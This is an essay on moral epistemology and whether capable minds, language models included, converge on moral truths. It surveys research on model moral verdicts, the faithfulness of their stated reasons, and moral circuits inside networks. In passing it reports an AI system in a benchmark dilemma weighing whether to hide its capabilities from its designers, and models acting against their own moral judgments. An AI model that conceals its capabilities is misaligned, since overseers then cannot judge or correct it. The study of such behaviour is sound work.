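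Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that knowing which acts are wrong is different from understanding why they are. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder about it. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes him without thinking further. If he is right, Hills says, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. To understand, she would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words and judge similar cases correctly herself.

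Hills thinks we should aim for understanding and not just for true beliefs. Paulina Sliwa disagrees. Her paper *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on other people's moral advice. Someone who knows that anger is distorting her judgment may do better to ask a sensible friend than to work out the answer for herself. This is a good defence of taking advice, but even if the friend is only repeating what she was told, the advice has to start with someone who has thought the question through.

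### Credit for doing the right thing

Whether a person deserves credit for doing the right thing also depends on their reasons. Immanuel Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so even a child can buy from him safely. If he does this only because a reputation for honesty is good for business, he acts as he should, but his act has no moral worth. Parfit says the same of his egoist, who keeps his promises to protect his reputation.

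In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly rejects Kant's view that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he mistakenly believes that doing so is wrong. She argues that Huck deserves credit because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes helping him right.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), Julia Markovits proposes that an act has moral worth if the person's reasons for doing it are the same as the reasons that make it right. She argues that a dog lover who risks his life to rescue strangers deserves credit even if he would have abandoned them to save his dog. Because moral worth doesn't require someone to do the right thing reliably, it is a poor guide to what they will do next, which is one of the things people usually want to learn from someone's reasons.

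On this view, a person's moral theory may matter less than the reason they act on. Most people who keep a promise do so because they made it, whatever theory they would defend. If having made the promise is part of why keeping it is right, a Kantian and a rule consequentialist who both act for that reason can deserve equal credit.

### The case for right action alone

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes to be paid, though the motive matters when we judge the rescuer's character. Similarly, the law requires a shopkeeper to charge honest prices, whatever his reasons for doing so.

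Mill held that motives don't affect whether an act is right. A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, objected that a tyrant might save his enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replied in a later edition that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his intention as well as his motive, because the rescue is the first step in a much worse act. This reply let Mill keep his view. But an onlooker who saw only the rescue would approve of it, and couldn't recognize the mistake without knowing more about what the tyrant intended.

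Right action may be enough for someone who has already received help. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whom to trust, because they have seen how the other person acts in only some cases. Agreement in past cases is some evidence of agreement in new ones, and better evidence if the reasons behind it also apply to the new cases.

Disagreement in verdicts can also hide agreement in reasoning. Two people may both think that only the dying patient's distress matters, yet disagree about the lie because they make different predictions about how he will react. Learning more about the patient could settle their dispute. It may do nothing to settle a dispute between someone who cares only about his distress and someone who thinks he has a right to know. The four possible combinations are:

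| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict** | Both think the lie is wrong because the patient has a right to know. | Both think the lie is wrong, one because the patient has a right to know and the other because such lies damage trust in doctors. |
| **Different verdicts** | Both care only about the patient's distress. One thinks the lie is right because it will comfort him. The other thinks it is wrong because he will find out and feel worse. | One thinks the lie is right because it will comfort the patient. The other thinks it is wrong because he has a right to know, even if the truth upsets him. |

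## What is known about moral judgment in language models

When asked whether a doctor was wrong to lie to her patient, a language model will usually give a verdict and reasons. Researchers can compare its verdicts with those of other models and of people, analyse the reasons it writes, or examine which parts of the network affect the verdict. The reasons may not describe how the model reached its verdict, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59.

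### The same dilemmas in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the language of a dilemma changes models' verdicts more than it changes the kinds of reasons they give. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models read dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, reasoned step by step and decided whether an act was permissible. Two of the four sets of dilemmas were originally in English and one was in Chinese, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other languages. Speakers of each language had answered the dilemmas in the fourth set, UniMoral.

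Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the models' verdicts matched the human answers. On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They also scored highest in English on the two sets of English origin. On the Chinese set, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

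To compare the reasons, Farid and colleagues had a second model label the ethical theories and reasoning steps in explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B. Utilitarianism was the leading theory in five languages, with 38 to 56 per cent of the total weight. In Hindi, the leading theory was deontology, with 38 per cent. Deontology judges acts by duties and rules. The reasoning steps, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle, were broadly the same in all six languages.

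This is the reverse of modular addition, where networks give the same answers by different procedures. It is possible because a label like "utilitarian" means only that an explanation is about consequences, so two utilitarian explanations can support opposite verdicts if they predict different consequences.

The contrast is weaker than it appears. On UniMoral, the human answers also vary between languages, so a model may score low in Hindi because Hindi speakers judge differently, not because its own answers changed. The translated sets avoid this problem by keeping the expected answers the same, but a model may still score lower in a language it processes less accurately. The finding about reasons rests on one model's explanations, and one expert checked the labels on only 40 of them, in English and Hindi. The labels are also broad, which makes agreement more likely.

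### Comparing models with people

Models and people can also agree on verdicts while giving different reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's responses to detailed real-life dilemmas. When most people agreed on a verdict, the models tended to give the same one, but their reasons drew on a narrower range of values than people's. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the variety of people's views.

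Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a survey based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and these differences grew as the models became more capable. If capability alone brought models to the same moral views, we would expect the differences to shrink.

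Good verdicts on textbook cases can also overstate a model's ability, because standard vignettes leave out much of the irrelevant detail. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that six models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral vignettes. But several did worse than people when they had to pick out the morally relevant facts from a mass of irrelevant detail.

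### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models reason about dilemmas that have more than one defensible answer. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system considers hiding how capable its counselling programs are so that its designers will feel comfortable releasing them. One criterion is that the reasoning should consider the system's obligations to the patients who would rely on these programs. A language model then checked which criteria each of 14 models met on half of the dilemmas.

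The researchers also tested whether the criteria favoured one verdict over another. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. At least in these cases, the score measured the quality of the reasoning separately from the verdict.

The models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations. (The second figure is the average of the scores listed for each model. The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent.) Their overall scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, though fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Longer reasoning tended to satisfy more criteria. For some commercial models, the researchers could grade only a summary of the reasoning.

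Language models' choices don't always match the moral reasons they give. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models gave justifications typical of the two highest stages, but some combined them with choices typical of lower ones. The paper suggests that the models may have picked up the language of the highest stages as a style during the training meant to align them with human preferences.

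### Whether the reasons produce the verdicts

If a model's stated reasons help produce its verdict, asking for them before the verdict should make a difference. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested this with 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model had to choose which of two groups to save, each with one to five people who varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. It reasoned before choosing in some cases and explained its choice afterwards in others.

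When the groups were unequal in size, models that reasoned before choosing were more likely to save the larger one. They scored 0.79, compared with 0.64 for models that chose first, on a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). Yet the models that reasoned first appealed less to consequences. On average, consequentialist reasons exceeded deontological ones by 5 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 23 points when they explained their choice afterwards. The 5-point gap is close to an even split, although the paper's abstract describes reasoning before the choice as favouring deontology.

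The reasons models gave before choosing were also more closely related to their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given afterwards may serve to satisfy the person asking. They acknowledge that they can't establish causality. Reasoning first changed the choices, but the extra text might have caused the change regardless of the reasons it contained.

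*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies situations in which models act against their own moral judgment. It compares the effect of moral reasoning before the act with that of a control, a non-moral task of the same length. Llama-3.1 acted against its judgment about 30 per cent as often after moral reasoning as after the control task. For OLMo-3 the figure was about 72 per cent, although a length limit cut off the reasoning in most runs. Naming the relevant moral norm, without further reasoning, produced about a third of the effect in OLMo-3. The content of the reasoning therefore matters, but part of its effect may come from reminding the model of a rule.

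In another experiment, MoReBench replaced models' reasoning with arguments written by experts. It used 30 dilemmas and three models (the paper's text and table disagree about which model was the third). Models changed their choice in 1.3 to 9.6 per cent of cases when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, and in 80.7 to 92.3 per cent when the expert argued for the other action.

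The researchers conclude that the written reasoning is probably faithful, meaning that it reflects how the models reach their verdicts. The experiment shows that the text of the reasoning can decide the verdict, but an argument for an action also indicates which action to choose. A model might lean towards a verdict before it writes anything, then write an argument for it and follow that argument. A better test would change a single reason without stating a conclusion, and check whether the verdict changed as that reason implies.

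### When people run out of reasons

People's stated reasons may not produce their verdicts either. Some of the best-known evidence comes from an unpublished paper by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy, *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000). They interviewed students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, and Haidt used it to support his view that intuition usually comes before reasoning.

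Critics reply that these students may have had good reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that participants tended not to believe the siblings' act was harmless. If so, they had a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer had asked them to set it aside. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012) that an act can be wrong because it risks serious harm, even if no harm results. But McHugh and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, still found some people who maintained a verdict while admitting they had no reason for it. Dumbfounding therefore seems to occur, but it is probably less common than the original interviews suggested.

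*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment closer to the one with replaced reasoning. People rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A trick with the clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that the ratings expressed the opposite view. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and many argued for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier, giving reasons that could not have produced their original ratings.

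The models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* produced sophisticated justifications even when their choices didn't match them. This mismatch is harder to notice than moral dumbfounding, in which people admit they have no reasons left for their judgment.

### Moral concepts inside models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues examined the internal activity of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights to find out how models represent moral ideas. For each of the five moral foundations, they averaged a model's activity while it processed scenarios about that foundation, such as acts of disloyalty, and subtracted its average activity for other scenarios. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity that should become stronger when a text concerns that foundation. They used breaches of ordinary social norms as a control.

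The researchers tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and found that the models separated the foundations in line with the labels. This structure was already present after the models had learned to predict text, and later training changed parts of it. When the researchers strengthened a direction inside a model, its moral answers shifted as they expected, so the models do more than repeat moral words.

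The moral foundations partly overlap inside language models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect each of six foundations in a model's activity. Each classifier gives a direction in that activity, and the similarity between these directions averaged 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for non-moral comparison concepts overlapped less. When a dilemma put foundations in conflict, the model's activity partly resembled a combination of those foundations, but most of it was specific to the conflict.

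### Is there a part for moral judgment?

A component that affects moral verdicts could respond to moral content, to any judgment of how someone behaves, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

They wrote 282 pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other. A moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve different norms:

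- prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip
- etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party
- aesthetics, such as trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion
- evidence, such as verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it

Another set described things without judging anyone's behaviour, such as the harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of the pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which most raters agreed with the intended category: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The raters also scored how much the pairs concerned morality on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for those about other norms.

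The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion weights. Each completed phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", with and without the word "morally". A phrase's score was the total probability of words such as "right" and "good" minus that of words such as "wrong" and "bad". The difference between the two versions' scores measures how much higher the model scores the better one.

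To find the attention heads behind this preference, they ran the model on the worse version, replaced one head's output with that head's output on the better version, and measured how much the score changed. They had used an earlier set of pairs to select ten heads in each model.

In the earlier search, 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words, which could have caused the difference. In the new experiment, every pair had the same endings and answer words. The researchers also measured each head's share of the total effect, so that pairs with large effects overall wouldn't distort the comparison. They wrote down their hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs.

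If the ten heads responded to moral content, their share should be larger for moral pairs than for other norms. If they responded to the word "morally", they should lose their importance without it. The results fitted neither prediction:

| | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Share for moral pairs ÷ share for other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share for moral pairs ÷ share for descriptive pairs | 1.19 | 1.09 |
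| Share for other norms ÷ share for descriptive pairs | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Preference lost on moral pairs when the heads are removed | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on other norms when the heads are removed | 28% | 21% |

The 97.5 per cent confidence intervals for the first row are 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96, both within the range the researchers had set in advance as no meaningful difference. Even without the word "morally", the ten heads had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

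The heads seem to help evaluate things as good or bad in general, not only when norms are involved. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for norms, even though the pairs don't involve judging anyone's behaviour. The heads also mattered on 400 scenarios from an existing test of moral judgment. Removing them took away 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing random heads took away 1 to 3 per cent.

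The word "morally" did mostly explain another apparent sign of moral content, a set of features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. These features were 70 to 99 per cent as active on non-moral phrases containing the word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral ones, and almost inactive when the word was missing.

The models can still tell moral matters from others. When they completed a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favoured the raters' category in 81 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five norms. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing a direction associated with moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and affected other pairs less or not at all. The models also often judged a harm to others more severely than the same harm to the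 person acting, as when a driver leaves a child's seatbelt unfastened instead of their own.

So these models judge a theft and a rude remark largely with the same components, and also represent that only the theft is a moral matter. Llama similarly uses the same units for sums, months and hours. But two verdicts can depend on different considerations earlier in the network even if they pass through the same attention heads.

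Liga and colleagues tested short English phrases and read the models' verdicts from evaluative words. When the models instead chose between two options, only about half were affected more by removing these heads than by removing any of the random sets. The researchers also didn't ask the models for explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's stated reasons match what these heads do.

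### What agreement between models can show

Liga and colleagues found the same organisation in all 14 models, but the 14 results are not independent. The models are seven pairs from only three families, and each pair is a base model and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. The researchers say the shared organisation may come from a shared training recipe.

Language models generally learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and developers tune many of them towards similar human preferences. This tuning can directly affect moral verdicts. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after training on human preferences, and all four became more likely to save the larger group. If several models condemn the doctor's lie, they may have learned this from the same people, though not necessarily by copying them word for word. When Farid and colleagues traced more than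 26,000 responses back to training text, only about 3 per cent of the wording matched exactly.

Researchers also understand much less about these verdicts than about modular addition. They can check a formula for modular addition against every sum, but they have no complete table of moral cases with agreed answers. Liga and colleagues can show that ten heads in each model affect its verdicts, but they don't know what those heads compute. Until someone works that out, we can't tell whether two models that both condemn the lie use the same algorithm.

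## From agreement in mathematics to agreement in morals

The convergence argument concerns capable minds of every kind, including some that don't exist yet. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Capable minds converge on mathematical truths.
2. They do so because these truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, and capable minds can find them.
3. Moral truths are like mathematical truths in this respect.
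4. Capable minds will therefore converge on moral truths.
5. A mind that accepts a moral truth will act on it.

Few philosophers defend every step. Derek Parfit came close to defending the first four. In *On What Matters* he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and escaped distorting influences. The last step matters most to people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out good without anyone making it so. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay against that hope, challenges them to argue that this would happen instead of assuming it.

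Most of the philosophers in this debate wrote before anyone had reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition, so the lessons drawn from such networks are not theirs. Queloz and Beckmann discuss the addition circuit, but as an example of what could justify trusting a model's answers.

### Same answers, same answer sheet

Networks with different designs and random starting weights can all learn to give the right answer to every sum. This supports the claim that capable minds converge on mathematical truths, at least in their answers. Researchers still disagree about whether the networks also converge on a procedure, because McCracken and colleagues see one algorithm where Zhong and colleagues saw two.

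Even the agreement on answers depends partly on which networks we count. Researchers say that a network that has only memorised its training examples hasn't learned addition. If "capable" means "gets the sums right", capable networks agree by definition. Likewise, if we count a mind as capable only when it condemns torture, all capable minds will condemn torture. The argument for moral convergence needs a measure of capability, such as skill at science or planning, that doesn't already include the moral answers.

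The networks give less support to the idea that minds agree because they have found facts that don't depend on minds. If a hundred pupils study the same answer sheet and all write 2 for 8 + 6 on a clock, the shared sheet explains their agreement. The networks do more than copy their training data, since they also get sums right that weren't in it, and one of Wang and colleagues' networks learned to add correctly even from data with mistakes in it.

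But a network extends whatever pattern it finds in the answers it is trained on. Gu and colleagues' networks also learned addition tables with shuffled rows, columns and symbols. If a shuffled table makes 8 + 6 come to 11, every network that has learned the table will answer 11. Nothing in their training could show them that people mean something else by addition. Their agreement is evidence that they can fit and extend a pattern, but not that they discovered arithmetic independently.

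Human mathematics offers better evidence of independent discovery. In the third century BC, Archimedes used 96-sided polygons to show that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. Around 1400, Madhava and his followers in southern India used an infinite series to calculate π correctly to about eleven decimal places. Their value falls between Archimedes' limits, and they couldn't have copied it, because nobody before them had a value that accurate.

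Arithmetic may also be the part of mathematics that best supports the argument. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) defends the view that the rest of mathematics is like geometry. For two thousand years, most mathematicians believed that a straight line has exactly one parallel through any point not on it. This is true on a flat surface but false on some curved ones, so two people who disagree about it may be describing different spaces. Clarke-Doane takes the same view of disputes about the basic principles for sets. If he is right, capable minds need not converge on these principles, since each could be right about a different structure.

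### Whether morals resemble mathematics

Philosophers have compared morals with mathematics since Plato, as Clarke-Doane (2024) recounts in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a summary of his book on the subject. G. E. Moore observed that someone adding 5 + 7 + 9 will get 34 if he first adds 5 + 7 and gets 25. He thought that moral mistakes were similar, but that it was harder to persuade people they had made one because morals are intricate. Hilary Putnam claimed that the arguments against moral facts were virtually identical to those against mathematical facts.

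Other philosophers deny that morality is like mathematics. Gilbert Harman pointed out that scientists appeal to mathematics when they explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral principles. Roger Crisp argued that people with different motivations might have developed different moral practices, whereas some mathematical beliefs develop because they are true.

Clarke-Doane thinks each side is partly right. In his view, our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or supported by observation than our moral ones. Anyone who rejects moral facts because we could never know them should therefore reject mathematical facts too. Paul Horwich replies that ordinary mathematics is supported by its role in science, and that nobody has shown that moral beliefs have comparable support.

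The difference Clarke-Doane sees is that questions about what to do need a single answer in a way that many mathematical questions don't. Two mathematicians with different geometries can both be right, but a doctor can't both tell her patient the truth, as one morality requires, and lie to him, as another does. Clarke-Doane's explanation is that no facts settle questions about what to do. If he is right, minds have a single question to agree about but no fact to lead them to the same answer. The philosopher Eklund objects that the idea of many equally good systems of norms has serious problems, and that Clarke-Doane says little about them.

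Sharon Street's objection, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), concerns where our values come from. She notes that people in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. A creature that attacked its young and sought out its predators would leave few descendants, so natural selection must have had a large influence on what we value.

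This is awkward for realists, who in Street's sense believe that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth. Street replies that this is poor science, because caring for one's children helps spread one's genes whether or not it is good.

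Natural selection may have steered people towards the same moral rules, much as training on the same correct answers steers networks towards the same arithmetic. Confucius and the rabbi Hillel both taught that we shouldn't do to others what we would hate ourselves, and neither is likely to have learned it from the other. Although they seem to have found the rule independently, both belonged to a species in which people who returned favours did well, so minds with a different origin might not share it.

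Street makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary story and accepts that reflection has also shaped our values. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts. T. M. Scanlon's version of realism does not rely on tracking, although *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that it faces another form of the dilemma. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, one of the most compelling replies is Katia Vavova's objection that Street's reasoning would lead us to doubt all our beliefs.

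Selection must also have shaped our sense of number. An ancestor who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out was better off believing that one was still inside. One common answer is that this belief helped only because it was true. *Ethics and Mathematics* notes that many philosophers think evolution raises a problem for moral facts but not for mathematical ones. Clarke-Doane denies that their origins set moral and mathematical beliefs apart. The networks can't help settle this dispute, because how a circuit adds has no bearing on whether there are moral facts.

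### A subject without an answer key

Even if there are moral truths, minds may be unable to work out new ones from those they already know. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that true statements form a connected web and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a language model could use these connections to fill gaps in its training text and correct errors. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) questions whether this would work in ethics.

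Queloz illustrates the idea with an example from Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains a single x. If we know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. The entries in the addition table are connected too, which is why a network can fill in most of the table from a small part.

Value pluralists, whose arguments Queloz uses, doubt that moral truths fit together like this. They think there are several basic values, which conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. If two of our beliefs about geography contradict each other, we conclude that at least one is mistaken. But the dying patient's doctor may have to accept that she ought to tell him the truth, because he has a right to know, and also that she ought not to, because it will distress him. This conflict doesn't prove she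 has made a mistake. David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argued that physics and chemistry study a level of reality below the one we see, but that in moral philosophy not very much is hidden.

Together with the results on irregular tables, this suggests that the convergence argument has a gap whether or not moral truths exist. Gu and colleagues proved that in a large Latin square chosen at random, every missing entry has a correct answer, but no learner can reliably work it out from the known entries. If moral truths were like that, minds of any ability could disagree about new cases. Queloz cites Sophie Grace Chappell, who stresses that someone can believe in real values without believing that those values form a system.

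Moral truths are unlikely to be as irregular as that. If it is wrong to lie to a patient, that is some reason to think it wrong to lie to a client. The dispute is about how far such connections extend. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to Queloz that the fault lies in the design of current AI systems, which takes no account of whether truths fit together in any subject. That may be true of language models, but Gu and colleagues' irregular tables suggest that the subject can also make the difference.

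Moral answers are also harder to check than arithmetic ones. Nanda and colleagues could test their network on sums they had held back from training. In ethics, researchers can hold back only people's moral judgments, and a model that predicts those correctly has learned what people think, which may not be what is right. A model trained on European opinion in 1700 could have passed such a test while classifying slavery as acceptable.

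On the forum LessWrong, the contributor john matrix reports preliminary evidence that reasoning systems reach ethical conclusions that their training objectives and prompts didn't specify. But language models learn from text full of moral argument, which could explain the result. A convincing test would need a capable system that had never been exposed to moral argument.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether an AI system can make true moral judgments at all. The usual theories explain moral judgments by the beliefs or attitudes they express, and an AI system may not have beliefs in the human sense. If two such systems both wrote that the doctor's lie was wrong, it would be unclear what they agreed about.

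### Different routes to the same verdict

An optimist can treat differences in reasoning as support for a shared verdict. If a Kantian and a consequentialist start from different principles and both condemn the doctor's lie, their agreement seems a better reason to condemn it than either argument alone. Scientists often reason this way. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) traces the practice of checking a result by several means back to Aristotle. It calls something robust if it stays the same whichever means we use, as when we both see and touch an object.

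Agreement between two methods can be much stronger evidence than either method's answer alone. Suppose two methods of adding modulo 113 each get 80 per cent of sums right, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the 112 wrong answers. Both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, but when both are wrong they give the same answer in only one case out of 112. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore more than 99.9 per cent.

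Agreement is weaker evidence for a moral verdict than for an arithmetic answer because there are fewer ways to be wrong. If the only options are that a lie was wrong or that it wasn't, two mistaken judges always give the same answer. If two judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, agreement raises the chance that they are right from 80 to about 94 per cent. If they make all their mistakes together, the chance stays at 80 per cent.

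The philosopher Robert Hudson discusses another argument of this type, the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. If each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right and they decide independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the other 100 copy the first voter, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent in this sense. For example, a clock network and a pizza network trained on tables with the same systematic misprint could both reproduce the error.

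*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines Jonah Schupbach's view that a new route to a result adds support if it rules out another explanation of the earlier results. A pizza network could rule out that an answer was a quirk of the clock algorithm, but not that it came from a misprint in the table, because both networks learned from the same table.

Moral theories have a similar weakness. Philosophers test them against many of the same intuitions about cases and revise the theories that fit badly, so some of the agreement between theories comes from the revisions. Language models are not fully independent either, because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Agreement between people whose societies had little contact is better evidence, but if Street is right, even they share an evolutionary history that could have led them to the same mistakes. Agreement between two judges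 who share only some of their mistakes is still stronger evidence than one judge's verdict, so the optimist's inference still has some support. With the figures above, the probability that two such judges are right when they agree would be between 80 and 94 per cent.

### Cases that nobody has met

A pessimist expects agreement to break down in new cases if different reasoning lies behind it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It relied on actors' names, some of which appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. On the original reviews, its answers would have looked much like those of a model that used the whole text, but they often flipped when researchers inserted the name of an actor with the opposite record.

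A model can also make mistakes in new cases even when its knowledge is sound. Queloz and Beckmann's example is a model that predicted a Manhattan taxi's next turn. It almost always chose legal turns, but did much worse when researchers forced the taxi away from its destination three-quarters of the time. A later analysis found an accurate map inside the model and traced the errors to the step that locates the taxi on the map. Two minds could likewise share a moral principle but disagree about a new case because one applied it badly.

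A model's good record is limited protection against this. Queloz and Beckmann point out that we need to know how the model has done in cases like the present one, and that deciding which cases are alike may take the same knowledge we wanted from the model.

The optimist can reply that if two procedures agree on every input, no new case can make them disagree. Once researchers have checked that a clock network and a pizza network give the same answer for every pair of numbers, the two will keep agreeing unless someone damages or retrains one of them.

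But nobody has a table of moral cases to check. Suppose that in 1900 one doctor believed people die when their heart stops for good, and another believed they die when their brain stops for good. They would have agreed about almost every patient. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. The two doctors would then have disagreed about whether taking such a patient's heart for a transplant was killing. They couldn't have found this disagreement in 1900 by going through their past cases.

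Checking the table protects the networks more than its finite size does. People will probably face only a finite number of moral decisions, but nobody can list them in advance. Clarke-Doane discusses a related suggestion by the physicist Sean Carroll about ordinary addition. If N is a number so large that nothing in the universe could ever add up to it, someone who adds in the usual way and someone who adds modulo N would agree on every sum they could apply to real things, although they compute different functions.

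Carroll thinks the two theories would be physically equivalent. Clarke-Doane replies that different criteria of equivalence are useful for different purposes. If we only want to know whether we can trust someone to count our change, the difference beyond N doesn't matter. In morals, such differences can come to matter, because inventions like the ventilator keep creating cases that people could not have faced before.

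We can sometimes prove that two moral theories agree without checking each case. A consequentialist who builds a ranking of outcomes from a rival theory's verdicts knows that the two will agree in every case. But people and language models don't acquire their moral views by copying a complete set of verdicts, so no such proof guarantees that they will always agree.

### If the networks share one algorithm

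If McCracken and colleagues are right, networks with different designs converged on the same method as well as the same answers. The analogy would then support the optimist more strongly than if the clock and the pizza were different algorithms. It would suggest that capable minds will also come to share their moral reasoning, at least in outline.

The outline that fits all the networks leaves out how they combine the waves for two numbers, although that step affects which sums have the narrowest margins.

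Impartiality might be a moral counterpart to the shared outline. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) suggests that the traditions of Mill and Kant may both call for impartial reasoning about everyone's goals. But even if all capable minds came to reason impartially, they could still disagree about whether a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor and transplant his organs to save five patients. A simple utilitarian, giving everyone equal weight, could conclude that the surgeon should, while an equally impartial Kantian could conclude that nobody may use the visitor like that.

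The comparison with the networks fails here. Clock and pizza networks give the same answers despite their differences because they compute the same function. The utilitarian and the Kantian don't compute the same function, even if they both reason impartially. An impartial judge might satisfy someone who wants a fair hearing in a dispute, but the visitor would need to know what the surgeon thinks impartiality allows.

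### Accepting a moral truth and acting on it

The arithmetic networks provide no evidence about whether a mind that accepts a moral truth will act on it, because all they do is give answers. Language models, however, can act against their own judgments, as the Llama model in *Principled Under Pressure* sometimes did even after reasoning about right and wrong.

The best-known reason to expect a gap is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) formulated it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be very good at all three, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

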